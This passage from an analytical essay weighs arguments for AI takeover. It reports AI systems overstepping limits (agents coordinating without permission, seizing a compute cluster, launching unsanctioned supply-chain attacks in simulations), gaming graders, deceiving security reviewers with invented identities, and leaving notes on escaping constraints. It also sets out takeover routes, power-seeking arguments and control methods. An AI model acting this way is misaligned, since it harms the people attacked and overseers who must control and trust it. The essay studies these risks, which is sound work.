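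The two accounts disagree less than they appear to. Grace argues against a rapid takeover by a few AI systems, whereas Karnofsky imagines a population of them as large as a society. Grace accepts that AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating. She and Karnofsky disagree mainly about whether millions of copies would act together as a society of their own or work separately for many different owners.

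The July incident is some evidence for Karnofsky's view, since hundreds of agents that were supposed to work alone formed teams without permission. But the agents were copies of very similar models with the same problem to solve. Grace also notes that people have AI tools of their own, so the fair comparison is between AI agents and people who use AI. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AI owners would not help if the AIs sided with one another. His reply depends on the assumption that the AIs would coordinate, which he does not argue for separately in the essay.

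### A route through the AI company

Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, gave a more specific account in August 2026. It begins with a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. The rogue agents recruit newer, more capable models. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the agents gain control of its operations and the models it develops next. Governments and armed forces may by then depend fully on those models, which could allow the agents to seize military and political power.

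Her account starts inside the company because it has the computing power and the newest models. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, she argues that the leading companies' own systems are the most worrying at any given time, since they are more capable than open-weight models and best placed to gain power. The AI in this account takes over an organisation that everyone else has come to rely on, so it never has to defeat society from outside.

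Cotra's remark that the Hugging Face incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover refers to this route. She was measuring from the reward hacking known six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test to make it pass or read an answer file it was not supposed to see. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted any one of them. She compares the two in terms of scale, cooperation, deceptiveness, and how ambitious and long-term the agents' aims were. She thinks that after another jump of the same size, agents could be motivated to try very hard to keep a hidden deployment running inside their company.

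So the figure is not a probability, and Cotra did not say that a takeover is more likely than not or that one would happen within six months. She forecast that within six months, agents would probably be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment. Asked whether they already could, she said she lacked "the expertise or visibility to fully answer".

There is also no scale for measuring half of a takeover. Cotra's comparison is mainly about how agents behave, and better cooperation between agents does not show how much a government depends on them. An incident could count as more than halfway to a takeover by her comparison even if most of the difficulty remained.

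Some evidence supports the beginning of her route. In July, agents cooperated without permission and briefly controlled an OpenAI cluster, though conspicuously. The agents could not launch new agents during the period that Cotra and her colleagues studied. But agents running a different model later used material that earlier agents had left behind, which faintly resembles winning over a newer model.

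Everything after that is conjecture, because there is no public evidence that agents have kept a deployment going for months, gained control of a company's research, or acquired power over a government. Cotra herself describes these developments as plausible. In the interview she says countries will "eventually" need AI generals and drone armies to compete, but she doesn't give a date.

The overall probability depends heavily on the conjectural parts of the route. If the route requires five developments in sequence, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of all five is about 33 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the total falls to about 3 per cent. These numbers are not Cotra's, and nobody has the evidence to choose between them.

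The most doubtful part of step 3 is the claim that dependence would give an AI power. Governments already depend on electricity companies, but those companies do not rule them. A government can regulate a supplier, replace it or send in the police. Dependence would give an AI power only if the government had no good substitute and could not tell when the AI was working against it.

Cotra and the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, give reasons to expect both problems. Patel expects most of the world's computing power to belong to OpenAI and Anthropic from 2028, so there may be few substitutes. Copies of one model also tend to think alike, so asking a second copy to check the first may not help. Patel suggests that if there were many independently built models, one of them would be more likely to expose a conspiracy. Cotra doubts that open-weight models could keep much stronger systems in check.

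### Handing over control without a break-in

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", a way for people to lose control that doesn't require any AI to break into a system or plan a takeover. In their scenario, AI systems take on more and more of people's work, and human influence over the economy, culture and government gradually declines. People end up, in a phrase quoted by Chin and colleagues, "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

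The argument is that institutions serve people because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. According to Dubber and Lazar, Kulveit and colleagues think this reliance on people helps keep society in line with human values. If AI systems did most of the work better and more cheaply, institutions would need people less and might gradually stop responding to what people want. This could happen even if each decision to hand work to AI made sense to the manager or minister who approved it.

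The account does not depend on steps 1 and 2, since people grant all the access themselves. The NCSC could repair every vulnerability in the country and the takeover could still happen. Commanding computers would also be nearly the same as having power over people, because the computers would already be doing the work through which people exercise power.

It is less clear whether the result would be an AI takeover. Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Gradual handover could end in disenfranchisement without any AI seeking to dominate anyone. It might also leave power with a few people who own the AI systems, which would be bad for everyone else but would not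 be an AI takeover.

The slow pace leaves people time to object, and they can reverse many individual decisions to use AI. A hospital can rehire its radiologists if an AI system performs poorly, but this becomes harder once they have retired and nobody has trained new ones. Competition also makes reversal harder, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that does not. Nobody has shown how close any country is to being unable to reverse its reliance on AI.

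### How much still depends on people

The best-supported objection is that society depends on physical work. People repair machines, drive lorries and load ships to supply electricity, food and computer chips. An AI that controls a factory's computers still needs someone to replace a broken part.

People can also run much of this equipment without computers. After a Russian cyberattack blacked out part of Kyiv in 2016, Ukrainian engineers switched to manual operation and restored power in just over an hour. Dubber and Lazar recommend investing in such non-digital backups to limit the damage from a rogue AI weapon.

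However, backups depend on people who know how to use them. Chin and colleagues warn that people's skills decline when they rely on AI for a long time, and that organisations may cut staff in the mistaken belief that AI can replace them. An outage that Maersk's employees could work around in 2017 might be much worse for a company where no one remembers how to take a booking.

Many participants in RAND's exercise thought the United States' current capabilities were insufficient to respond to a global cyberattack of the kind described, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if rogue AI agents were responsible. They wanted the government to make infrastructure more resilient and write a detailed response plan before any crisis. Their pessimism partly reflects the scenario, in which the agents had already spread very widely.

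RAND also studied whether AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who assessed the last-resort measures against a rogue AI, led the study and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked at nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

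The team concluded that people are very hard to wipe out. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team could not rule out extinction through engineered diseases or deliberate, extreme warming of the planet, but it found that either would be immensely difficult to bring about and could not happen by accident.

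According to Scientific American, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people to support it.

Vermeer's team thinks an AI would need all four to succeed, but that someone could plausibly build one that has them, perhaps unintentionally.

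This does not settle whether a takeover is possible, because extinction and takeover are difficult in different ways. An AI could take over without killing anyone, so the survival of a few hundred thousand people in remote places would not stop it. But it would have to keep people under its control, which an AI seeking extinction would not have to do. Both goals seem to require physical control and human help, but an AI that had taken over would not need to carry on without people, since it could leave them at work.

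In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an interview in Asterisk, Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems combined with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing without human labour. If a plague killed everyone, such systems could still repair their machines and run their power stations. Until something like this exists, an AI that destroyed society would soon destroy itself. People could also resist an AI by refusing to do the work it depends on.

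Refusal works only if enough people join in, and they depend on the same power stations as the AI does. An AI could also pay people or deceive them, which Karnofsky gives as one way AIs could be dangerous without bodies. Most of those who helped would not need to know what they were helping with, just as a builder need not know what a warehouse is for. In the AISI incident, an agent tried to deceive strangers into helping it, but they did not cooperate.

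Robots are another possible answer. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that a software update might one day be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. They count self-driving cars, drones and household machines as well as robots that look like people, and expect them to far outnumber the American government's civilian and military workforce. Large numbers alone would not make robots an independent workforce, though, since a delivery drone cannot repair a power station. The researchers see greater danger in robots that can move freely, handle objects skilfully and run a capable AI on board. They recommend designing most robots for specialised tasks, requiring minimum levels of security, and banning the riskiest combinations of abilities. They also want governments to start before the technology arrives, because afterwards would probably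 be too late.

The most important reply may be that an AI could wait, and so would not have to overcome today's dependence on people. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky compares hostile AIs to a population planning a revolution, which mostly holds off until it sees a real chance of winning. Until then, the AIs would behave well and let people build the robots, hand over the jobs and connect the systems. He expects some warning signs, but doubts they would be enough for people to stop the revolt in time.

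The agents in the July incidents showed no such patience. They took large risks within days to pass a test and barely considered how people would respond. An AI that waited for years would have to keep its aims through many replacements and upgrades, or pass them on to its successors, while its developers continued to retrain and inspect it. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that more time would give people more chances to notice something wrong, though she did not think it was obvious that they would.

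## Whether a capable AI would want control

Step 4 is the claim that an AI able to take control of society might want to. Its defenders argue that an AI could have a reason to seek power whatever its aims were, because almost any aim would be easier to achieve with more resources and no interruptions. They do not usually imagine an AI that hates people.

### Power as a means to other ends

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives". He imagined a robot built only to play chess. The robot cannot win games while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has a reason to break into other computers, because they would help it find better moves. Omohundro predicted that such a robot would do both, and copy itself too, unless its designers took special precautions. He also expected advanced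 AI systems to protect their goals from change, because the chess robot, for example, would play less chess if it had a different goal.

Bostrom made the argument more general in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), which defends two claims. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent AI need not be kind. The second, which he calls instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals are useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His examples are staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

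Goals can conflict even when they seem compatible. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but each project needs energy, and if there is not enough for both, the two people will compete for it. An AI and people could likewise have compatible goals for the world and still compete for electricity.

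Having a goal is not enough for this argument to apply. A route planner looks for the fastest way home, and owning the roads would help it, but the program only ever compares routes. The argument assumes four further things about an AI:

- Its aims are large or open-ended enough for more power to keep being useful.
- They last long enough for power gained now to pay off later.
- It considers any means that would work, including ones that nobody suggested.
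- It does not care enough about honesty, obedience or human welfare to rule a takeover out.

A company could supply the first two without meaning harm, for example by telling an AI to maximise the company's revenue over the next ten years. The last two depend more on how the AI works and what it learned in training.

### The choice as a formula

An AI that would benefit from control might still do better by cooperating. Suppose that V measures how well a successful takeover would serve its aims, F how well a failed attempt would, and C how well continued cooperation would. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the AI gains by trying when

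pV + (1 − p)F > C

If success is better for the AI than failure, this means p must be greater than (C − F) / (V − F). The values below are invented to show how the threshold moves.

| Success (V) | Failure (F) | Cooperation (C) | Attempt pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 or more | never |
| 100 | 50 | 60 | 0.2 |

The more an AI can get by cooperating, the more likely a takeover must be to succeed before it is worth attempting. If the AI can get everything it wants by cooperating, no chance of success is high enough. In the last row, the threshold is low because the AI loses little if it fails. This would be the case if people responded to a failed attempt by restarting the same model.

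The formula also shows how an AI could turn against people without any change in its goals. With the values in the first row, an AI with a 10 per cent chance of success would cooperate, because an attempt is worth 10 to it and cooperation is worth 60. If it later becomes capable enough to succeed 70 per cent of the time, the attempt is worth 70 and it defects. Its earlier good behaviour need not have been a pretence, since it may never have considered a takeover while the odds were so poor. But tests from that period would have been a bad guide to its later behaviour.

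Growing ability need not have this effect. People might treat a more useful AI better, or give it more of what it wants, which would raise C along with p. They might also replace it sooner, which would lower C.

The formula describes an AI that compares outcomes and picks the best. An AI that refuses to deceive people, whatever it would gain, does not make this comparison. A very low value for V could represent its refusal, but then the formula only restates that the AI does not want a takeover. Nobody knows what V, F and C would be for any existing model, or whether current models have preferences stable enough for such numbers to mean much.

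### Grace's objections

Grace accepts that, for many fixed goals, an agent that always did whatever best served its goal would want to control nearly everything. She notes exceptions for goals that are easy to satisfy or concern only the near future. She mainly doubts whether AI systems will be agents of this kind.

She argues that real systems lie on something like a spectrum. A thermostat is at one end, a thermostat that also works the windows is further along, and a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit is far beyond that. She thinks many useful systems could be well away from that extreme. For example, a household robot could run on a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would reliably tidy the house without looking for new ways to get houses tidied.

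The usual reply is that companies will pay for AI that finds its own way to a goal, and so will push systems along the spectrum towards more single-minded pursuit of goals. Grace agrees that this incentive exists but sees an opposing one. If systems cause damage by pursuing goals too single-mindedly, customers will want less single-minded ones, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways. She admits that customers would still accept too much risk, because some of the harm would fall on other people.

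A second reply is that an AI with inconsistent preferences would have a reason to make itself more consistent, and so more like the agent in the argument. Grace doubts that this would reliably happen. She imagines an agent whose preferences run in a circle. It prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its view of oranges and pears is unstable and decides to value them equally. But it still prefers bananas to pears, pears to apples, and apples to bananas, so it is as inconsistent as before.

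Modest aims make a takeover unattractive because they leave little to gain. If an AI wants only to keep one house tidy, cooperation might be worth 99 to it, a successful takeover 100 and a failed one 0, so it would need to be more than 99 per cent sure of success. But a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour. Bostrom has argued that even an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips might keep gathering resources, because it could never be quite certain that it had counted correctly. Attempting a takeover would put the paperclips at risk, however, so his argument works best for an AI so powerful that it could hardly fail.

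Grace also questions how close an AI's goals need to be to ours. People disagree about values, so "human values" covers a range. From one person's point of view, a future decided by an AI with goals in that range might be no worse than one decided by other people. She thinks training could get close enough, and compares it with image generators, which learn to draw faces from examples and almost never leave out the nose.

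The comparison has a weakness, because producing typical examples is easier than correctly judging the extreme ones that a search can find. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that would score as highly as possible with neural networks trained to recognise objects. They found patterns that people could not recognise but that the networks classified as familiar objects with over 99 per cent confidence. An AI that had learned a good approximation of human values might likewise do well in ordinary situations but go badly wrong if it searched the whole world for whatever fitted that approximation best. Whether it would search this way depends on how single-minded it is.

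Grace herself raises a worse possibility, that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue its own. Its real goals could then be almost anything, and more training examples would not bring them closer to ours.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to an earlier part of the argument. In his view, the fact that power would be useful to an agent does not imply that the agent will pursue it, much less that it will go as far as disempowering humanity. An extra million pounds would help most people with their plans, but very few rob banks to get it.

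His paper *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* examines attempts to close this gap with mathematics. The best-known attempt is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved in 2021 that in certain environments, keeping options open is the best strategy for most possible goals. For example, suppose an agent can either let itself be switched off, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which gives it a choice of three others. If each of the four states is equally likely to be the agent's goal, staying on is better for three goals out of four.

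The result is sound, but it is a proportion of all possible goals. Developers train for some goals and against others, so the proportion in practice could be far higher or lower than three in four. The theorem is also about ideal strategies, which trained models may not follow. And an agent that avoids being switched off keeps an option open, which is far less drastic than overthrowing a government.

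Defenders of the argument can answer the comparison with bank robbers. Most people who might rob a bank expect the police to catch them, and many also think robbery is wrong. A sufficiently capable AI would have less to fear from the police, so its behavior would depend on whether it had something like the moral restraint. This reply is reasonable, but it concedes most of Thorstad's point. The usefulness of power is then not enough to show that an AI would seek control, and the argument needs evidence about which aims and restraints training produces.

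### Whether training teaches models to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. These two outcomes look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

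*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish reward-seeking from other motives. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI used AI to write thousands of fictional memos, news articles and academic papers, then trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers used training because a capable model might disbelieve preferences stated in its instructions or recognise that it was being tested.

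Both copies then faced a coding task that forced them to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor. The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in one training run. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders prefer honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders prefer finishing |
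|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both versions broke their promise less often in the right-hand column, whereas a model that followed OpenAI's leaders would have broken it more often there. The difference between the columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the training run.

The team also tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. When the preferences of these other authorities conflicted with one another, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not just more easily influenced by anything it read.

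In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version of it trained to cheat on tests. The original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86. They conclude that learning to reward-hack may make a model care more about reward in general.

The o3 versions had no safety training, so they were not the model that the public used, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The effect may also not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a LessWrong post, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. This was one person's course project, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces models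 that seek reward.

Apollo Research's theoretical paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, suggests one possible reason for such differences. It gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that if developers spend the same computing power on a more varied set of tasks, training will favour strategies that work across many of them. Trying to work out what the grader will reward is one such strategy.

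Varied training could favor strategies that work across many kinds of task. Suppose that a model makes 100,000 training attempts. If they cover 10 kinds of task, a trick that works for only one kind gets about 10,000 chances to be rewarded. If they cover 1,000 kinds, it gets about 100. A strategy that works everywhere gets 100,000 chances in both cases. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis, reached a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model. It found that enough variety in training could make reasoning about reward dominant, even in an AI that was initially very unlikely to reason that way. Companies want varied training because it makes models more broadly capable, but it could also make their aims worse. The size of this effect in the training of commercial models is still unclear.

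Seeking reward also does not necessarily mean seeking control. In a 2022 essay, Cotra argued that a sufficiently capable model that cared about reward would eventually do best by taking over the process that gives out reward and making sure nobody could take it back. This is Omohundro's argument applied to reward instead of chess. It assumes that the model cares about future reward as well as its score on the current task, which Højmark and colleagues did not test. They also leave open whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. In the second case, the model would have no reason to please graders once they could no longer affect it.

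### The September simulations

A more direct test is to give a model the chance to do serious harm in order to complete a task. After the incidents of July 2026, UK AISI built simulations to test this and ran them on GPT-6 Astra before its public release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also cites a similar incident involving a Meta model.

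In each simulation, the model had to complete a difficult hacking exercise against a specified target. Its earlier attempts had failed, and it seemed to have internet access that nobody had mentioned. Another AI model simulated the computers, websites and people it encountered. The testers wrote 100 scenarios, ran each five times, and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks.

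*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model would try to slip malicious code into software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra got as far as trying to deliver such code in 29 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 per cent, and GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, in none. Many runs ended with the model stuck at an earlier stage, so the rates might have been higher with more time. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra invented several identities and used them to argue against security reviews that had correctly found a problem.

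The model often reasoned about whether the attack was allowed. It sometimes classified the target as off limits and went ahead anyway, reasoning that the attack would be harmless, that no rule forbade it, or that there was no other way to finish. The testers looked more closely at runs of the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks. In 82 per cent of these runs, the model asked for permission to do something specific. It always received the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of the runs it treated this reply as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written it.

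Clearer instructions made attacks much less common. The original instructions listed which parts of the network the model could attack. When the testers added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, attacks in the ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs (52 per cent) to 4 of 49 (8 per cent).

These percentages do not estimate how often GPT-6 Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use. The testers designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, and OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked much of it. In OpenAI's own tests, the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because a model can behave better across a broad range of work but worse in a particular situation, such as a hard task with an unexpected shortcut.

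The main weakness of the simulations is that the model may have realised they were not real. Souly and colleagues believe this explains some of the attacks, though they still find the behaviour concerning. An attack on people the model believes to be imaginary is weak evidence that it would harm real ones. But the model was unreliable at judging what was real. It sometimes spotted actual mistakes in the simulation, and sometimes pointed to mistakes that reviewers could not find. A model that attacks whatever it thinks is imaginary could therefore attack something real.

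### Trying too hard, or the beginning of something worse

There are two main ways to read the simulations and the July incidents. One is that the models were pursuing the tasks people gave them, but too persistently and with too little restraint. The other is that this behavior is how dangerous aims begin.

The first reading fits the present evidence better. In July, most of the agents were trying to satisfy a scorer. In the simulations, adding one sentence prevented most of the attacks. An AI with a settled plan to gain power would have had no obvious reason to abandon the plan because of that sentence. Bronson Schoen, an Apollo Research researcher who worked on the o3 study, also leans towards this reading. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he doubts that the incidents show models secretly working towards long-term goals and thinks that current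 models mostly seek reward.

But he adds that a model with a long-term goal could behave exactly like one that was only gaming a test, which makes it hard to decide between the readings. Obedience to a clear instruction isn't conclusive either, because a model waiting for a better chance would also obey. Schoen expects the ambiguity to matter more as companies train models on much longer tasks. Longer tasks might also weaken the objection that an AI's aims are short-term, since a model that works on one project for months has more use for resources that take weeks to acquire.

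Two observations support the second reading. Reuters, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, reported that one OpenAI agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints. The notes may reflect an aim that extends beyond a single task, although the report does not establish why the agent wrote them. Attack rates in AISI's simulations also rose with each newer OpenAI model, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and the newest may only have been better at carrying out an attack that the others would also have tried.

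The two readings are closer than they seem, because Omohundro's chess robot is also pursuing its task too hard, and his argument doesn't require a second, hidden goal. The agents of 2026 differ from the robot in the scope and duration of their aims. As far as anyone knows, the agents had no use for other people's systems once their test was over.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that a mild first incident is no reason to worry less. When the first cloud of a forecast hurricane brings only light rain, nobody concludes that the hurricane will be harmless, because everyone knows it will be stronger towards the centre. AI, he points out, has likewise been getting more capable for years. The comparison is persuasive about ability (p in the formula) but less so about aims. If models continue to want little from a takeover, or cooperation continues to serve them well, a rising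 chance of success need not lead them to attempt one. The incidents are too few and too recent to show how models' aims are changing.

### The case against "rogue"

Some people who take the incidents seriously object to calling the agents "rogue." In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), the journalist Glyn Moody calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and obscures important issues. Training had rewarded habits of this kind in the July agents, and the test let them act on those habits, so they had not turned from loyalty to rebellion as the word suggests.

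Calling an AI "rogue" blames the machine and can also draw attention away from the people responsible. Moody describes another incident, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board and impersonated its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before the public did, and people made the decision to delay telling anyone.

Sourbut's types of rogue activity and Bengio's definition of a rogue AI use the word "rogue" more carefully. Neither requires an AI to resent its makers, so Moody's objection is stronger against the headlines than against the argument for step 4.

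These agents were highly competent at pursuing something slightly different from what their developers wanted, so calling the incidents malfunctions would be misleading in a different way. A broken machine usually does its job badly, and the remedy is to find the broken part.

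## Why the ability to take control would put the weight on goals

Step 5 is the claim that reliable goal alignment is the central problem. Even if everyone agreed that a very capable AI might want control, people could still choose between changing what it wants and preventing it from acting on those wants. Defending step 5 therefore requires explaining why the AI's goals deserve more of the effort.

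### Limiting options and shaping goals

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides the ways of controlling an AI into capability control, which restricts what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. The philosopher John Danaher, in a summary for IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, lists four kinds of capability control:

- Boxing confines the AI to a sealed environment with few channels to the outside.
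- Incentive design gives it reasons to cooperate, such as rewards it would lose by misbehaving.
- Stunting limits its abilities or the information it receives.
- Tripwires are automatic checks that shut it down at signs of danger.

Bostrom also describes several kinds of motivation selection. Developers could write rules or goals directly into the AI, or give it aims so modest that it has little reason to affect the wider world. They could have it work out what people would want after careful thought. Or they could start with a mind that already has decent motives and make it more capable.

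He thinks developers must have their methods in place before an AI becomes superintelligent. After that, the AI could have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of a lead over everyone else to dominate the world completely.

Carlsmith's more recent essays make a similar distinction between option control and motivation control. His earlier *Option control* points out that an AI's options depend on its surroundings as well as its abilities. A better lock takes away a burglar's option of entering a house without making him any worse at picking locks.

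Carlsmith complains that people who write about alignment concentrate on the extremes: AI systems that would be trustworthy with any amount of power, or safeguards that would hold however bad an AI's motives were. Societies reduce theft by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, without relying entirely on either. If step 5 means that goals are the only thing worth working on, this is a good reason to reject it.

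### From "cannot" to "will not"

The more defensible version of step 5 rests on a short inference.

1. People are safe from an AI only if it cannot take control or will not.
2. As AI becomes more capable, people can rely less and less on "cannot".
3. They will therefore have to rely on "will not", which depends on the AI's goals.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reconstruction of the book's argument, similarly argues that people need to control a superintelligence by designing its values, because capability control is ineffective against it.

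Premise 1 is hard to dispute, apart from the possibility of luck. Premise 2 needs support, and there are three main reasons to believe it. First, a barrier that stops today's model may not stop next year's. AISI's hardest cyber range, for example, stopped models for only a few months.

Restrictions are also hard to maintain because people want to use the AI. Carlsmith notes that if they had no use for a superintelligence, they could keep it locked in a box. But an AI needs access to the outside world to do a job like running a company, so every useful job weakens the restrictions a little.

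The third reason is that restrictions need people or machines to enforce them. Carlsmith expects that heavily restricting a superintelligence would require a great deal of work by minds roughly as capable as it is. Other AI systems would probably have to do most of this work, so the restrictions on one AI would depend on other AIs choosing to enforce them.

The weakness of premise 2 is that its "cannot" depends on the defenders as well as the AI. Carlsmith doesn't think it's obvious that any single AI will ever be able to take over the world, and he wants people to make sure that none can. Bostrom is also less single-minded than the reconstruction suggests. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 14*, part of an online reading group on his book, he says the question is which set of control methods best suits the situation. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same group, observes that boxing,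 stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence. Stalling would still be valuable if people used the time to work on the AI's goals.

So the inference applies only once an AI has dangerous options that people cannot block. Carlsmith calls this situation "vulnerability to motivations". In his example, a developer knows that its AI could break through the developer's security and copy itself out, and is counting on the AI not wanting to. The vulnerability is local if a failure would be limited and recoverable, and global if humanity could permanently lose control as a result.

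Developers can be in this situation without realising it. In July 2026 OpenAI was relying on the ExploitGym agents' willingness to stay in a sandbox that could not hold them, though the company believed the sandbox was keeping them off the internet. That vulnerability was local, since people eventually shut the agents down. Carlsmith thinks continued AI development will probably lead to a global one.

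### The arithmetic of reliability

A simple formula shows how good an AI's goals would have to be. Suppose AI systems get N opportunities to take control. At each one, w is the chance that the AI would use the opportunity against people, and s is the chance that it would succeed if it tried. A given opportunity then ends in takeover with probability ws. If the opportunities are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is

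1 − (1 − ws)^N

The table uses invented values and a million opportunities.

| Chance the AI would try (w) | Chance it would succeed (s) | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 1% |

Even an AI that would misuse only one opportunity in a million would be more likely than not to take over, given enough opportunities, if its attempts always succeeded. Alignment therefore has to be reliable, and good behaviour in typical use is not enough.

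Nobody knows what N would be. There could be hundreds of millions of copies of a model, as in Karnofsky's illustration, but a copy doing a task like correcting spelling has no opportunity to take over the world. N could be very small for years and then grow quickly as people gave AI systems more access.

Supporters of step 5 often overlook that w and s enter the formula in the same way. People could reduce the 63 per cent risk in the third row to 1 per cent by making the AI a hundred times less likely to try, making its attempts a hundred times less likely to succeed, or giving it a hundredth as many opportunities. Goals become central only if people cannot keep s low, and that claim has to rest on the evidence for steps 1 to 3, not on the formula.

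The formula also treats w and s as unrelated, but they would probably be related in an AI that weighs its chances before acting. Suppose that an attempt would certainly succeed at a thousand of the million opportunities and certainly fail at the rest, so that s averages 0.001. An AI that made one attempt on average, at random, would take over with a probability of about 0.1 per cent. If it still made one attempt on average but only at the thousand good opportunities, the probability would be about 63 per cent. The averages of w and s are the same in both cases, so people who measured only the averages could not tell the two AIs apart.

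Failed attempts also serve as warnings. When s is 0.001, an AI would fail 999 times, on average, before it succeeded. If people noticed the first failure and fixed its cause, the total risk could not exceed 0.1 per cent, however badly aligned the AI was. When s is 1, there are no failures to learn from. A low s therefore reduces risk more than an equally low w, provided that people act on the warnings. It is not encouraging that in June OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop a test run after a monitoring tool raised an alarm.

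### Copies that share a fault

Independence is the formula's least realistic assumption. Copies of a model have the same weights, so if one copy would misuse a certain kind of opportunity, the others probably would too. Carlsmith expects their alignment to be highly correlated. He thinks there would also be some correlation between successive versions of a model, and between models that different companies train by similar methods.

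Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has a hidden fault that makes every copy use every opportunity, and that without the fault no copy ever would. The average value of w is then 1 in 100. With a million opportunities and s at 0.001, the formula gives a risk of over 99.9 per cent. The true risk is about 1 per cent, and would stay there even with a billion opportunities, because the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the fault exists.

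Shared faults can therefore make a takeover less likely than the formula implies, but they also make any failure much worse. If only one copy in a million went wrong, the others could report it or help stop it, but if they all had the same fault, the copies assigned to watch for trouble would have it too, and the copies could help one another, which would raise s. In July most of the agents on the message board joined the attack, and investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

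Correlation also limits what a good record can show. If a million copies of one model have behaved well in ordinary work, that is little evidence of how they would behave in a situation none of them has met. On the other hand, if developers find a fault in one copy, they have found it in all of them, and they can retrain the model once and replace every copy.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) sorts decisive advantages by how many AI agents would have to go wrong, and how closely together. He counts copies as one agent if they work towards the same result in the world.

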